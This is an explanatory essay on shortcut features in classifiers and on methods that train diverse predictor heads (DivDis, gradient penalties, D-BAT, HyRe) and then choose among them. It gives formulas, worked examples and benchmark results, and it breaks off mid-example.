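# Training diverse hypotheses to separate shortcut features from intended features

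## When two rules fit the same training data

Training data for a classifier often fit more than one rule. Some machine-learning methods deal with this by training several predictors to fit the data while disagreeing on new, unlabeled inputs, then using a little extra information to choose among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, and every photograph of a camel shows it on sand. A classifier can score 100% on these photographs by recognising either the animals or the ground beneath them. The two rules give different answers only on photographs that break this pattern, such as one of a cow in a desert.

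The animal is the intended feature, the property that the labelers wanted the model to learn. The background is a shortcut feature (many papers write "spurious feature"), which predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. The labeled photographs are the source data. The target data are unlabeled photographs from the conditions in which people will use the classifier, and some of them break the pattern. If the shortcut and the intended feature agree on every labeled example, the correlation is complete. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, express this as a correlation coefficient between the features of exactly 1 on the source distribution and below 1 on the target distribution.

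If even 2% of the labeled cows stood on sand, an engineer could find those photographs and give them more weight until the background classifier scored badly in training. Daniels and colleagues point out that most work on shortcuts uses a method like this. It can't be used when the correlation is complete, because the labeled data then contains no such photographs.

### The near-optimal set

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that a given network can represent, and let $L(f)$ be the error of a function $f$ on the source distribution. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as

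$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it. Training data that two or more different rules fit equally well are underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the word to the whole training pipeline, which is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data.

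The standard check in machine learning, scoring each candidate on held-out labeled examples, can't help here. Wherever two functions differ, at least one is wrong, so if each errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the source distribution, they differ on at most $2\varepsilon$ of it. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a held-out set of 1,000 photographs would contain about 20 disagreements at most, and two rules that both fit perfectly would produce none. Adding a million more photographs of cows on grass wouldn't help. Guarantees from learning theory have the same limitation. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that two predictors can have comparable guarantees on the training distribution and still disagree elsewhere.

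Many more rules fit the training data than the two a person would think of. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits labels the animals correctly whatever the pixel's color, while another labels them correctly when the pixel is red and swaps cats and dogs when it isn't. Nobody expects training to produce the second rule, but it fits every labeled example, and a network could represent it nearly as easily as the first.

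Unlabeled target data make the set of functions manageable. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as the same if they agree on every target example. With ten target photographs and two possible answers, that leaves at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ distinguishable functions, however many the network can represent. If the top-left pixel is red in all the target photographs too, the strange rule and the sensible one count as the same function. That is harmless as long as the target photographs resemble the ones the classifier will later be used on.

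An average score can hide which rule a model has learned. A test set of 200 photographs might contain 90 cows on grass, 90 camels on sand, 10 cows on sand and 10 camels on grass. The background classifier gets 180 right, or 90%. An animal classifier that gets one photograph in ten wrong in each group also scores 90%. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst, distinguishes the two. It is 0% for the background classifier and 90% for the animal classifier.

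### Simplicity bias

Even when two rules fit the training data equally well, training can be more likely to produce one than the other. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, tends to find the simpler rule, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. They then built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Either half is enough to predict the label, and a network given only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. Yet all four standard image networks they trained on the stacked images used only the digit. Randomising the photographs had essentially no effect on the networks'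 outputs, while randomising the digits scrambled them.

Models trained on synthetic data relied on one simple feature instead of 249 harder ones, even when the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time and the harder features always did.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves for one small case that gradient descent learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The paper studies a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two input bits differ, but a third bit nearly always matches the label. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut works and to 0 on the exceptions, where it fails. The proof applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero. For a fixed share, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the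 network eventually also learns the intended rule.

Why more data sometimes rescues a network, and sometimes can't, comes out of an account by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule itself, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's poor predictions cost. Say the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label. It becomes the cheaper of the two after 10,000 examples. Under complete correlation it saves nothing per label, so the shortcut stays cheaper at every $N$.

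But what counts as "easier" depends on the training procedure. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position also indicated the digit. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learned the features one at a time, strongest first, while networks trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, learned them together. On the same data, the SGD network ended up relying more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, the Muon network was better at recognising digits without the pixel. So simplicity bias can help or hurt, depending on whether the intended feature is the stronger one.

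### Why ordinary ensembles don't help

An obvious remedy is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points, or "seeds", and hope that they find different rules. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, using collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds. For each of the four images, they randomised the other three and looked for the most accurate network, where chance accuracy is 50%.

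| Block | Network trained with only this block predictive | Best of 32 ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| Photographs of objects | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The first column of figures shows that the other three blocks were not too hard to learn, yet the ensemble learned the digit rule 32 times.

Lee and colleagues got a similar result on a set of bird photographs in which every labeled waterbird appeared over water and every labeled landbird over land. An ensemble of two ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better network raised that only to 36.0%, because the two differed so little. When the researchers instead trained two predictors to differ and picked the better one in the same way, it reached 82.4%.

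Seeds do matter in other settings. D'Amour and colleagues changed only arbitrary details such as the seed and got predictors that behaved differently on stress tests, in applications from medical imaging to language. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested several methods for adding diversity in language modelling, and none clearly improved on plain random ensembles outside the training distribution. Seeds may affect which rule a model learns when several are about equally easy to learn, but not when one is much easier than the rest. The second case calls for deliberate diversity.

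### The chest drain

The best-known real case is a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed a classifier's errors on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed were patients without a drain.

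They measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a classifier gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the classifier ranks most pairs backwards.

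The pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It did worse where detection matters more, because a patient with a drain is already in treatment and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Drains and pneumothorax were not perfectly correlated, since only 80% of the positive cases in the test set had a drain. The classifier had probably learned something about the disease as well, because 0.77 is well above chance.

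*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) reports a starker case. Drain and disease usually went together in the training data, with a drain in 75% of the positive cases. A standard network scored an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease agreed, and 0.226 where they conflicted. In more than three quarters of the conflicting pairs, it ranked the healthy patient with a drain above the sick patient without one. Kina and Petersen then left the network unchanged but rescaled its scores separately for images with and without drains, and both AUROCs became 0.73. A pure drain detector would have scored near 0.5, so the network must still have represented the disease. The test set held only 100 images, and 75% is far from complete correlation, but the result gives some encouragement to methods that look for a second rule inside a shared network.

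Some models show a smaller gap. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain despite being annotated as having none, which makes the small gap hard to interpret.

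### Diversify, then disambiguate

Lee and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called DivDis. In the first stage, diversify, they train several predictors that fit the source data but differ on the target data. These predictors are heads (separate output layers on a shared network), and an extra loss term pushes their predictions on target data toward statistical independence. In the second stage, disambiguate, they choose among the heads using information that the source labels do not contain.

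The second stage needs that information. A geographer who wants a classifier of grass and sand could supply the same photographs as the zoologist, with the same two labels. A procedure that uses nothing else must return the same classifier to both, so one of them will get the wrong one. Teney and colleagues note that a collection of photographs of activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, could just as well train a recogniser of places with the same labels. Unlabeled target photographs can reveal that two rules differ, but not which one is intended.

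Choosing between the rules can take very little extra information. One label on a cow in the desert is enough to choose between the animal classifier and the background classifier. Lee and colleagues request labels for the target examples where the heads disagree most, and on the stacked digits and photographs, a single label was enough to find the better head. A person can also look at a map of which part of the image each head uses and pick the one that uses the right part.

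All of this assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer on the deciding example, which is easy when the example is a cow in a desert. But suppose a model learns to judge statements from labels that people supplied, and those people were right about every statement in the training data. The rules "this is true" and "people say this" then fit the labels equally well, and they give different answers only on statements that people get wrong. Could the same two stages still separate these rules, and who would supply the deciding label?

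## Training heads to give independent answers (DivDis)

DivDis, which Lee and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023, runs both stages on a single network. A shared body turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and each of $N$ heads computes its own prediction from that list. Most of the experiments use two heads. Extra heads add few weights. In one experiment, going from two heads to four raised the total from 3,428 to 3,496.

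At each training step, DivDis draws a batch of labeled source examples and a batch of unlabeled target examples, runs both through the network, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of three penalties. Processing two batches instead of one roughly doubles the time and memory of a step.

### The objective

The first penalty, cross-entropy, keeps every head accurate on the source data. For each example, the penalty is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the head gives to the correct label. This is about 0.1 when $q$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $q$ is 0.1. With this penalty alone, the heads would probably all learn the same shortcut, as the members of ordinary ensembles do.

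The second penalty is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target data. It measures how much one head's answer helps in predicting the other's. For heads $i$ and $j$ it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of target examples on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares of each answer for each head separately. Heads really output probabilities, so the code multiplies the two heads' probabilities on each example and averages the products over the batch.

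A head can cheat on this penalty by giving the same answer to every target example. A constant answer contains no information about anything, so its mutual information with any other head is 0. The third penalty discourages this by comparing each head's answers with the label proportions $\pi(a)$ that the user expects in the target data:

$$R_i = \sum_{a} p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

If the user expects equal numbers of cows and camels, the penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for a head that classifies every target photograph as a cow, and zero for a head that classifies half of them as cows. When the source and target data probably have similar proportions, the user can use the proportions in the source labels.

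The full objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( C_i + \lambda_2 R_i \right) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij}$$

where $C_i$ is the cross-entropy of head $i$ on the source data, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the other two penalties. Lee and colleagues treat the third penalty as optional. Dropping it cut worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on bird photographs with complete correlation, but changed it by less than one percentage point on two tasks with photographs of faces.

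If both heads give every target photograph a 50% chance of being a cow, their mutual information is 0 and their proportions are exactly right, even though neither head uses a rule to classify the photographs. Daniels and colleagues point out that DivDis has no term that pushes the heads toward confident predictions on the target data.

### Why independence and not disagreement

Suppose two heads each call 50 of 100 target photographs cows. The table gives their mutual information for different amounts of agreement.

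| Both "cow" | Both "camel" | Only head 1 "cow" | Only head 2 "cow" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, each of the four combinations has a share of 0.25, which is also the product of the separate shares, $0.5 \times 0.5$. Every term is therefore $0.25 \ln 1 = 0$. In the top row the heads are identical. Two combinations have a share of 0.5 and the others never occur, so the sum is

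$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The bottom row gives the same sum, because the two combinations that occur are again twice as common as they would be if the heads were independent. If you know one head's answer, you know the other's, whether the second head copies the first or reverses it.

Lee and colleagues preferred independence to plain disagreement because two heads can disagree completely while using the same feature. For example, one head might answer "camel" exactly when the other answers "cow". Such a head can still fit the source labels if the target photographs look different in some way, say because they come from another camera. The network can then learn to answer correctly on source photographs and reverse its answers on target ones. A penalty on agreement alone would favor this behavior, while a penalty on mutual information gives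 it the worst possible score. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini et al., 2023) instead trained models to disagree on the unlabeled data.

DivDis also assumes that the two features are independent in the target data. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules minimises the mutual-information penalty only if this assumption holds, which requires a mix rate of 0.5 when both features are balanced.

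### What the heads learn on a simple problem

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square centered at the origin. The source data contain only the upper-left quarter, labeled 0, and the lower-right quarter, labeled 1. The target data cover all four quarters. A classifier can fit the source labels perfectly by separating left from right, which is the intended rule, by separating the upper half from the lower half, or by drawing a diagonal line between the two labeled quarters.

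If both heads learn the diagonal rule, their mutual information is 0.69. If one head switches to the left-right rule, the heads disagree on a quarter of the square and their mutual information falls to 0.13. If the other head then switches to the upper-lower rule, they disagree on half of the square and their mutual information falls to 0. No other pair of straight lines through the center fits the source labels and has zero mutual information.

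In the experiment, the two heads at first learned nearly the same rule as an ordinary network, so their mutual information rose as their cross-entropy fell. After about 100 steps they separated, and one ended up using the horizontal position while the other used the vertical. This happened even when the researchers added noise to the horizontal position, which made the intended rule harder to learn and slightly inaccurate on the source data. When 20 heads were restricted to straight lines, they spread over the whole range of lines that fit the labels, including the diagonal.

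But the penalty doesn't by itself pick out sensible features. If two balanced heads fit the source labels and disagree everywhere in the two unlabeled quarters, their mutual information is 0 regardless of which head answers 1 at which points. One head could answer 1 on the left half of each unlabeled quarter and 0 on the right half, while the other does the reverse. The heads found clean rules instead because the network tends to learn simple ones, so DivDis partly depends on the simplicity bias it is meant to overcome. Daniels and colleagues list the same limit for their own method, since heads can learn to disagree based on unrelated features as long as they still fit the source labels.

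Whether DivDis finds the intended rule also depends on the make-up of the target data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that, on a similar two-dimensional task, DivDis found both rules when the unlabeled data were balanced but missed the intended rule when the features were inversely correlated.

### Choosing a head

Once the heads differ, someone has to pick one. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do this, and every way that picks the best head produces the same classifier.

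In active querying, the program ranks target examples by the total gap between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, and a person labels the top $m$. Suppose that for a photograph of a cow in a desert, one head gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.08. The gap is 0.87, so the photograph ranks near the top. A photograph of a cow on grass, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93, ranks near the bottom. The program then selects the head that gets the most labels right. The default was 16 labels, which the researchers found was enough to identify the better of two heads.

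Random querying means labeling a random sample of target examples. People can do the labeling before anyone trains the network, but this method wastes labels. When two heads give the same answer to an example, its label changes both their scores equally, so it can't help to choose between them. If the heads disagree on 10% of the target data, nine in ten random labels don't help. On the stacked digits and photographs, random querying needed about 32 labels, while one actively chosen label was enough.

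The remaining option is to compare maps of the parts of an image that each head uses, which requires no target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make these maps for a stacked image from the source data, on which both heads predicted the same label. One head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph, so a person who knows that the label should depend on the photograph can choose the right head from that one image. If people have already outlined the objects in a data set, a program could make the comparison instead. Comparing maps only works if the two features occupy different parts of the image. For example, a map that highlights a face won't show whether the head used the person's age or their expression.

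### How many labels the choice needs

The paper's appendix gives a bound for random querying. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in target error rate between the best head and the second best. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random target labels. The proof notes that the best head is sure to win if every head's measured error rate is within $\Delta/2$ of its true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on the averages of random samples, limits the chance that a single head misses that margin to $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. The chance that at least one of the $N$ heads misses it is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

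With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, the bound is 36 labels. Twenty heads raise it only to 54, because $N$ appears inside a logarithm. The gap has a much larger effect. If it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the bound for two heads rises to 877, though a wrong choice also matters less when the best two heads are almost equally good.

The bound is also higher than the number of labels needed in practice. On the stacked images, the better head scored a little over 75%, and a head that used only the digits would score 50%. That gap of 0.25 gives a bound of 141 labels, although about 32 were enough in practice. The bound also only covers picking the best available head, so if none of the heads has learned the intended rule, no number of labels will help.

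### Results with complete correlation

Lee and colleagues' results all date from 2022 and come from image and text classifiers that are small by current standards. For the hardest tests, the researchers took existing benchmarks and removed every source example that broke the correlation.

One of these benchmarks, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The DivDis appendix swaps the two large counts, but *Just Train Twice* (2021) puts waterbirds at 23% of the training images, which matches the counts above.) The researchers deleted the two small groups from the source data and used the benchmark's validation images, which include all four groups, as the unlabeled target data. They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity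 photographs, using four pairs of attributes. They also used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can use negation as a shortcut.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on these tasks. Group DRO is an older method that trains a network to do well on whichever labeled group it currently handles worst.

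| Intended feature | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation of two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

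DivDis did much better on four of the six tasks and somewhat better on a fifth. The comparison with Group DRO is lopsided, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Group DRO had no unlabeled target data, and without examples that break the correlation, it had no useful examples to give more weight to.

DivDis did worse than ordinary training on wavy hair, probably because wavy hair is already the easier feature for a network to learn. An ordinary network got 87.0% of the target examples right on average. Training the heads to give independent answers may therefore only make the head that learned wavy hair less accurate.

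The ensemble experiment on the bird photographs is better evidence for the diversity penalty itself. Two ordinary networks scored 34.8%, far below DivDis, even when target labels picked the better one. Teney and colleagues' method, which penalises models for having similar gradients, reached 33.4% in Lee and colleagues' implementation. The labels could have picked out a good bird classifier from either ensemble, but neither contained one. The 34.8% is a bit odd, because ordinary training scored 7.0% in the table, but DivDis was far above both.

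DivDis also needed fewer target labels than methods that train on them. Lee and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on bird and celebrity photographs. One added the newly labeled examples to the training data. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network on the source data and then refitted its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels beat both alternatives with 128. Some of this advantage must come from the unlabeled target images, which the alternatives didn't use. But choosing between two rules it has already learned should also take fewer labels than learning a new one.

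On the stacked digits and photographs, ordinary training, Group DRO and a method called JTT all scored about 50%, which is chance, while DivDis scored over 75%. Its lead shrank as the source data included more examples that broke the correlation, and the methods performed about equally well when the source and target data had the same make-up. So DivDis's second head had learned to use the photographs, but much less well than Shah and colleagues' network, which reached 95.4% when it saw only the photographs.

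Lee and colleagues also tried more than two features at once, using Teney and colleagues' four-image collages. With four heads, the best accuracy for each block was 99.4% for digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs of objects. Networks trained with only one block predictive did about as well on digits and 11 to 15 points better on the other three blocks. The four heads learned much of the second and third features but hardly any of the hardest one. Two heads did worse on every block, so the user needs at least a rough idea of how many rules to look for.

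### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Results are more mixed when the source data contain some examples that break the correlation. The main competing method in this setting is JTT ("Just Train Twice"), which trains a network briefly, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. They tend to be cases where the shortcut fails.

Both methods have settings to tune. Tuning for worst-group accuracy requires validation examples labeled for both the shortcut and the intended feature, while tuning for average accuracy requires only ordinary labels. All the figures in the table are worst-group accuracies, and Lee and colleagues took those for JTT from *Just Train Twice*.

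| Benchmark | How tuned | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Worst-group accuracy | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Average accuracy | 40.6% | 55.0% |

DivDis depends much less on group labels for tuning, but its 55.0% on CelebA is poor. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) reports 47.2% for ordinary training, so DivDis recovered only a small part of what JTT gained with group labels.

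In this task the network must recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Blond people make up 15% of the training faces and blond men 0.9%, so about one blond person in 17 is a man. If the target faces are similar, hair color and gender are far from independent, and the mutual-information penalty pushes the heads away from the correct solution, in which one head learns hair color and the other learns gender. This would explain the weak result, though Lee and colleagues didn't test it. None of their four completely correlated CelebA tasks uses hair color and gender.

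It is also unclear how easy DivDis is to tune. Lee and colleagues tried a grid of values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the ordinary Waterbirds data, and the settings with the best accuracy on held-out source data also tended to have the best worst-group accuracy on target data. They concluded that labeled source data are enough for tuning. Daniels and colleagues, working with complete correlation, found that DivDis's loss on held-out source data was roughly uncorrelated with its performance on test data. The two findings are compatible because the ordinary Waterbirds source data include 240 birds on the wrong background, while completely correlated data include none. But complete correlation is the case that most needs a method like DivDis. When Daniels and colleagues ran DivDis on the ordinary Waterbirds data, its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points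 between runs. This is well below the 81.0% and 85.6% in the table.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on two medical data sets in which nobody had created the shortcut on purpose. One is the collection of chest X-rays in which a drain is a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. They trained two heads, using unlabeled X-rays of which half showed a drain. For patients without a drain, the AUROC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737. For patients with one, it barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. The method therefore helped the group without the shortcut, but only slightly, and most of the gap between the two groups remained.

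The other is Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumors in images of lymph node tissue from a hospital that contributed no labeled data. It has 455,954 labeled source images and 600,030 unlabeled ones. DivDis reached 90.4%, and the best of the five rival methods in Lee and colleagues' table, Noisy Student, reached 86.7%. The rivals' figures come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), which also reports 91.4% for SwAV, a method missing from that table that first trains the network without labels. Ordinary training scored 70.8%, or 82.0% when the researchers randomly varied the colors and other details of the training images. DivDis came close to the best result, but its unlabeled images came from the benchmark's validation set, while its rivals used unlabeled images from the target hospital. It also isn't clear that this task has two competing rules as the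 bird photographs do, so the result is weaker evidence that DivDis can separate a shortcut from an intended feature.

### Choosing among heads in larger models

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) later applied the choosing stage to much larger models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. These were reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. People want different things from a chatbot, so data pooled from many users also fit more than one rule. The method, HyRe, attaches 100 heads to a reward model and has no penalty that pushes them apart. The heads differ because each has a fixed random network whose output is added to the head's own.

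HyRe also uses all the heads, giving head $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{-L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the number of newly labeled examples that the head gets wrong. A head with no mistakes gets about 7.4 times the weight of a head with two. This is safer than choosing a single head when a label may be wrong or several heads are about equally good.

The gains were modest. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% before the change. Weighting the 100 heads equally gave 87.1%. Choosing the weights using one labeled example from each part of the test gave 86.5%, using five gave 88.5%, and using ten gave 89.7%. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, but the researchers could find them only by using the test answers.

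On four other data sets, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras, HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally, probably because, according to the paper, none of the heads had learned the behavior that the new conditions required. Random variety among the heads seems to be enough when the training data already contain a mixture of people's preferences. It failed on the completely correlated bird photographs, where the heads had to be trained to give different answers before any of them was worth choosing.

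## Penalising shared gradients, rewarding disagreement and generating images

DivDis needs unlabeled examples that break the correlation, and sometimes nobody has collected any. Teney and colleagues had already trained models to differ using only the labeled source data. Their method compares which parts of the input each model's answers depend on, rather than comparing the models' answers on new inputs.

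### The gradient penalty

A classifier's input gradient is a list with one number per pixel, giving how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In a collage, a classifier that uses only the digit has a gradient of zero everywhere else. The method adds a penalty for every pair of models $i$ and $j$ and every source example $x_k$, so that the full objective is

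$$\sum_{i} C_i + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k} \nabla g_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(x_k)$$

where $C_i$ is again the cross-entropy of model $i$ on the source data, $g_i$ is the score it gives to its top answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The dot multiplies the two gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results. For an image with two pixels, the gradients (2, 0) and (2, 0) give a penalty of 4, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) give 0.

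The reason to expect different answers on new inputs comes from a first-order approximation. Near a training example, a model's score is roughly

$$g_i(x) \approx g_i(x_k) + (x - x_k) \cdot \nabla g_i(x_k)$$

Cross-entropy forces all the models to have about the same first term. If their gradients differ, their scores move apart as $x$ moves away from the training data.

Teney and colleagues first trained the models one after another, but each new model only used another pixel of the same digit. Training them all at once worked better. For each block of the collages, the table compares the accuracy of the best model with that of a network trained on collages where only that block was predictive.

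| Block | Only this block predictive | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| House numbers | 89.7% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 59.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| Photographs of objects | 68.7% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

Ordinary networks with different seeds had scored about 50% on everything but the digits. The diverse models also specialised, and in a set of 32, the best model for house numbers scored 79.3% on them but about 51% on digits and on objects. On the three harder blocks, 32 models did better than DivDis's four heads, even though DivDis had unlabeled target images.

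Gains on real photographs were much smaller. On photographs of people doing things in typical places, the best of 64 models scored 67.1%, up from 64.9%, but an older penalty on the size of the gradients reached 67.0%. On the completely correlated bird photographs, Lee and colleagues' version of the method did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

Someone still has to choose a model, and Teney and colleagues suggest using a small labeled set from conditions where the shortcut fails, or having an expert inspect maps of the gradients. For their main results they did neither and reported the model that scored best on each test set, so these figures are upper limits on what choosing without the test set would give. On the activity photographs they also tuned $\lambda$ on the test set, because they found no other reliable way.

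They did check that the choice carries over to other data. From models trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, they picked the one that classified paintings best, then used it to find horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. Its AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for an ordinary network picked the same way.

### Fewer models, but more data

In September 2022 the team added a note to the paper saying they had extended the method to require fewer models. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) present the extension in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They found that the original penalty is too easy to satisfy. An image with 1,000 pixels has 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so many models can have a penalty of zero while each uses a different pixel of the same digit. Pagliardini et al. had the same problem when they trained pairs of models with the gradient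 penalty on stacked digits, and neither model in a pair learned either feature well.

The extension adds a second penalty,

$$\lVert P(\nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient that matches how real images vary. It is learned in advance from unlabeled images. Real images rarely differ in one isolated pixel, so a model that depends on a single pixel gets a high penalty.

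With both penalties, the best of eight models averaged 76.2% over the four blocks. The researchers then switched the penalties off and trained each model a little longer on the pixels it used most, which raised the average to 84.8%, close to the ceiling of 85.5%. The original penalty reached only 79.2% with 128 models. With eight models, it reached 64.2% in this comparison but 73.7% in the original paper. The improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks.

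However, the unlabeled collage images came from the training and test sets together and covered every combination of the four blocks. The version that needs few models therefore uses the same kind of data as DivDis.

The extension also gives some evidence of how many labels are needed to choose a classifier. On the tumor images of Camelyon17, the best of 12 classifiers scored 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The researchers had again used the test labels to pick the best one, but a modest number of target labels would probably have been enough. When they set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set.

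### Contradicting earlier models (D-BAT)

If unlabeled target data are available, the simplest way to make two models differ is to reward them for giving different answers on those data. D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the first on the target data. Any further model must disagree with all the earlier ones.

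Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two models give to "cow" for an unlabeled photograph. The penalty is

$$-\ln\left( p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2 \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives "cow" a probability of 0.95. If the second gives it 0.90, the models agree, and the penalty is

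$$-\ln(0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90) = -\ln 0.14 \approx 1.97$$

If the second gives it 0.10, the models disagree, and the penalty is

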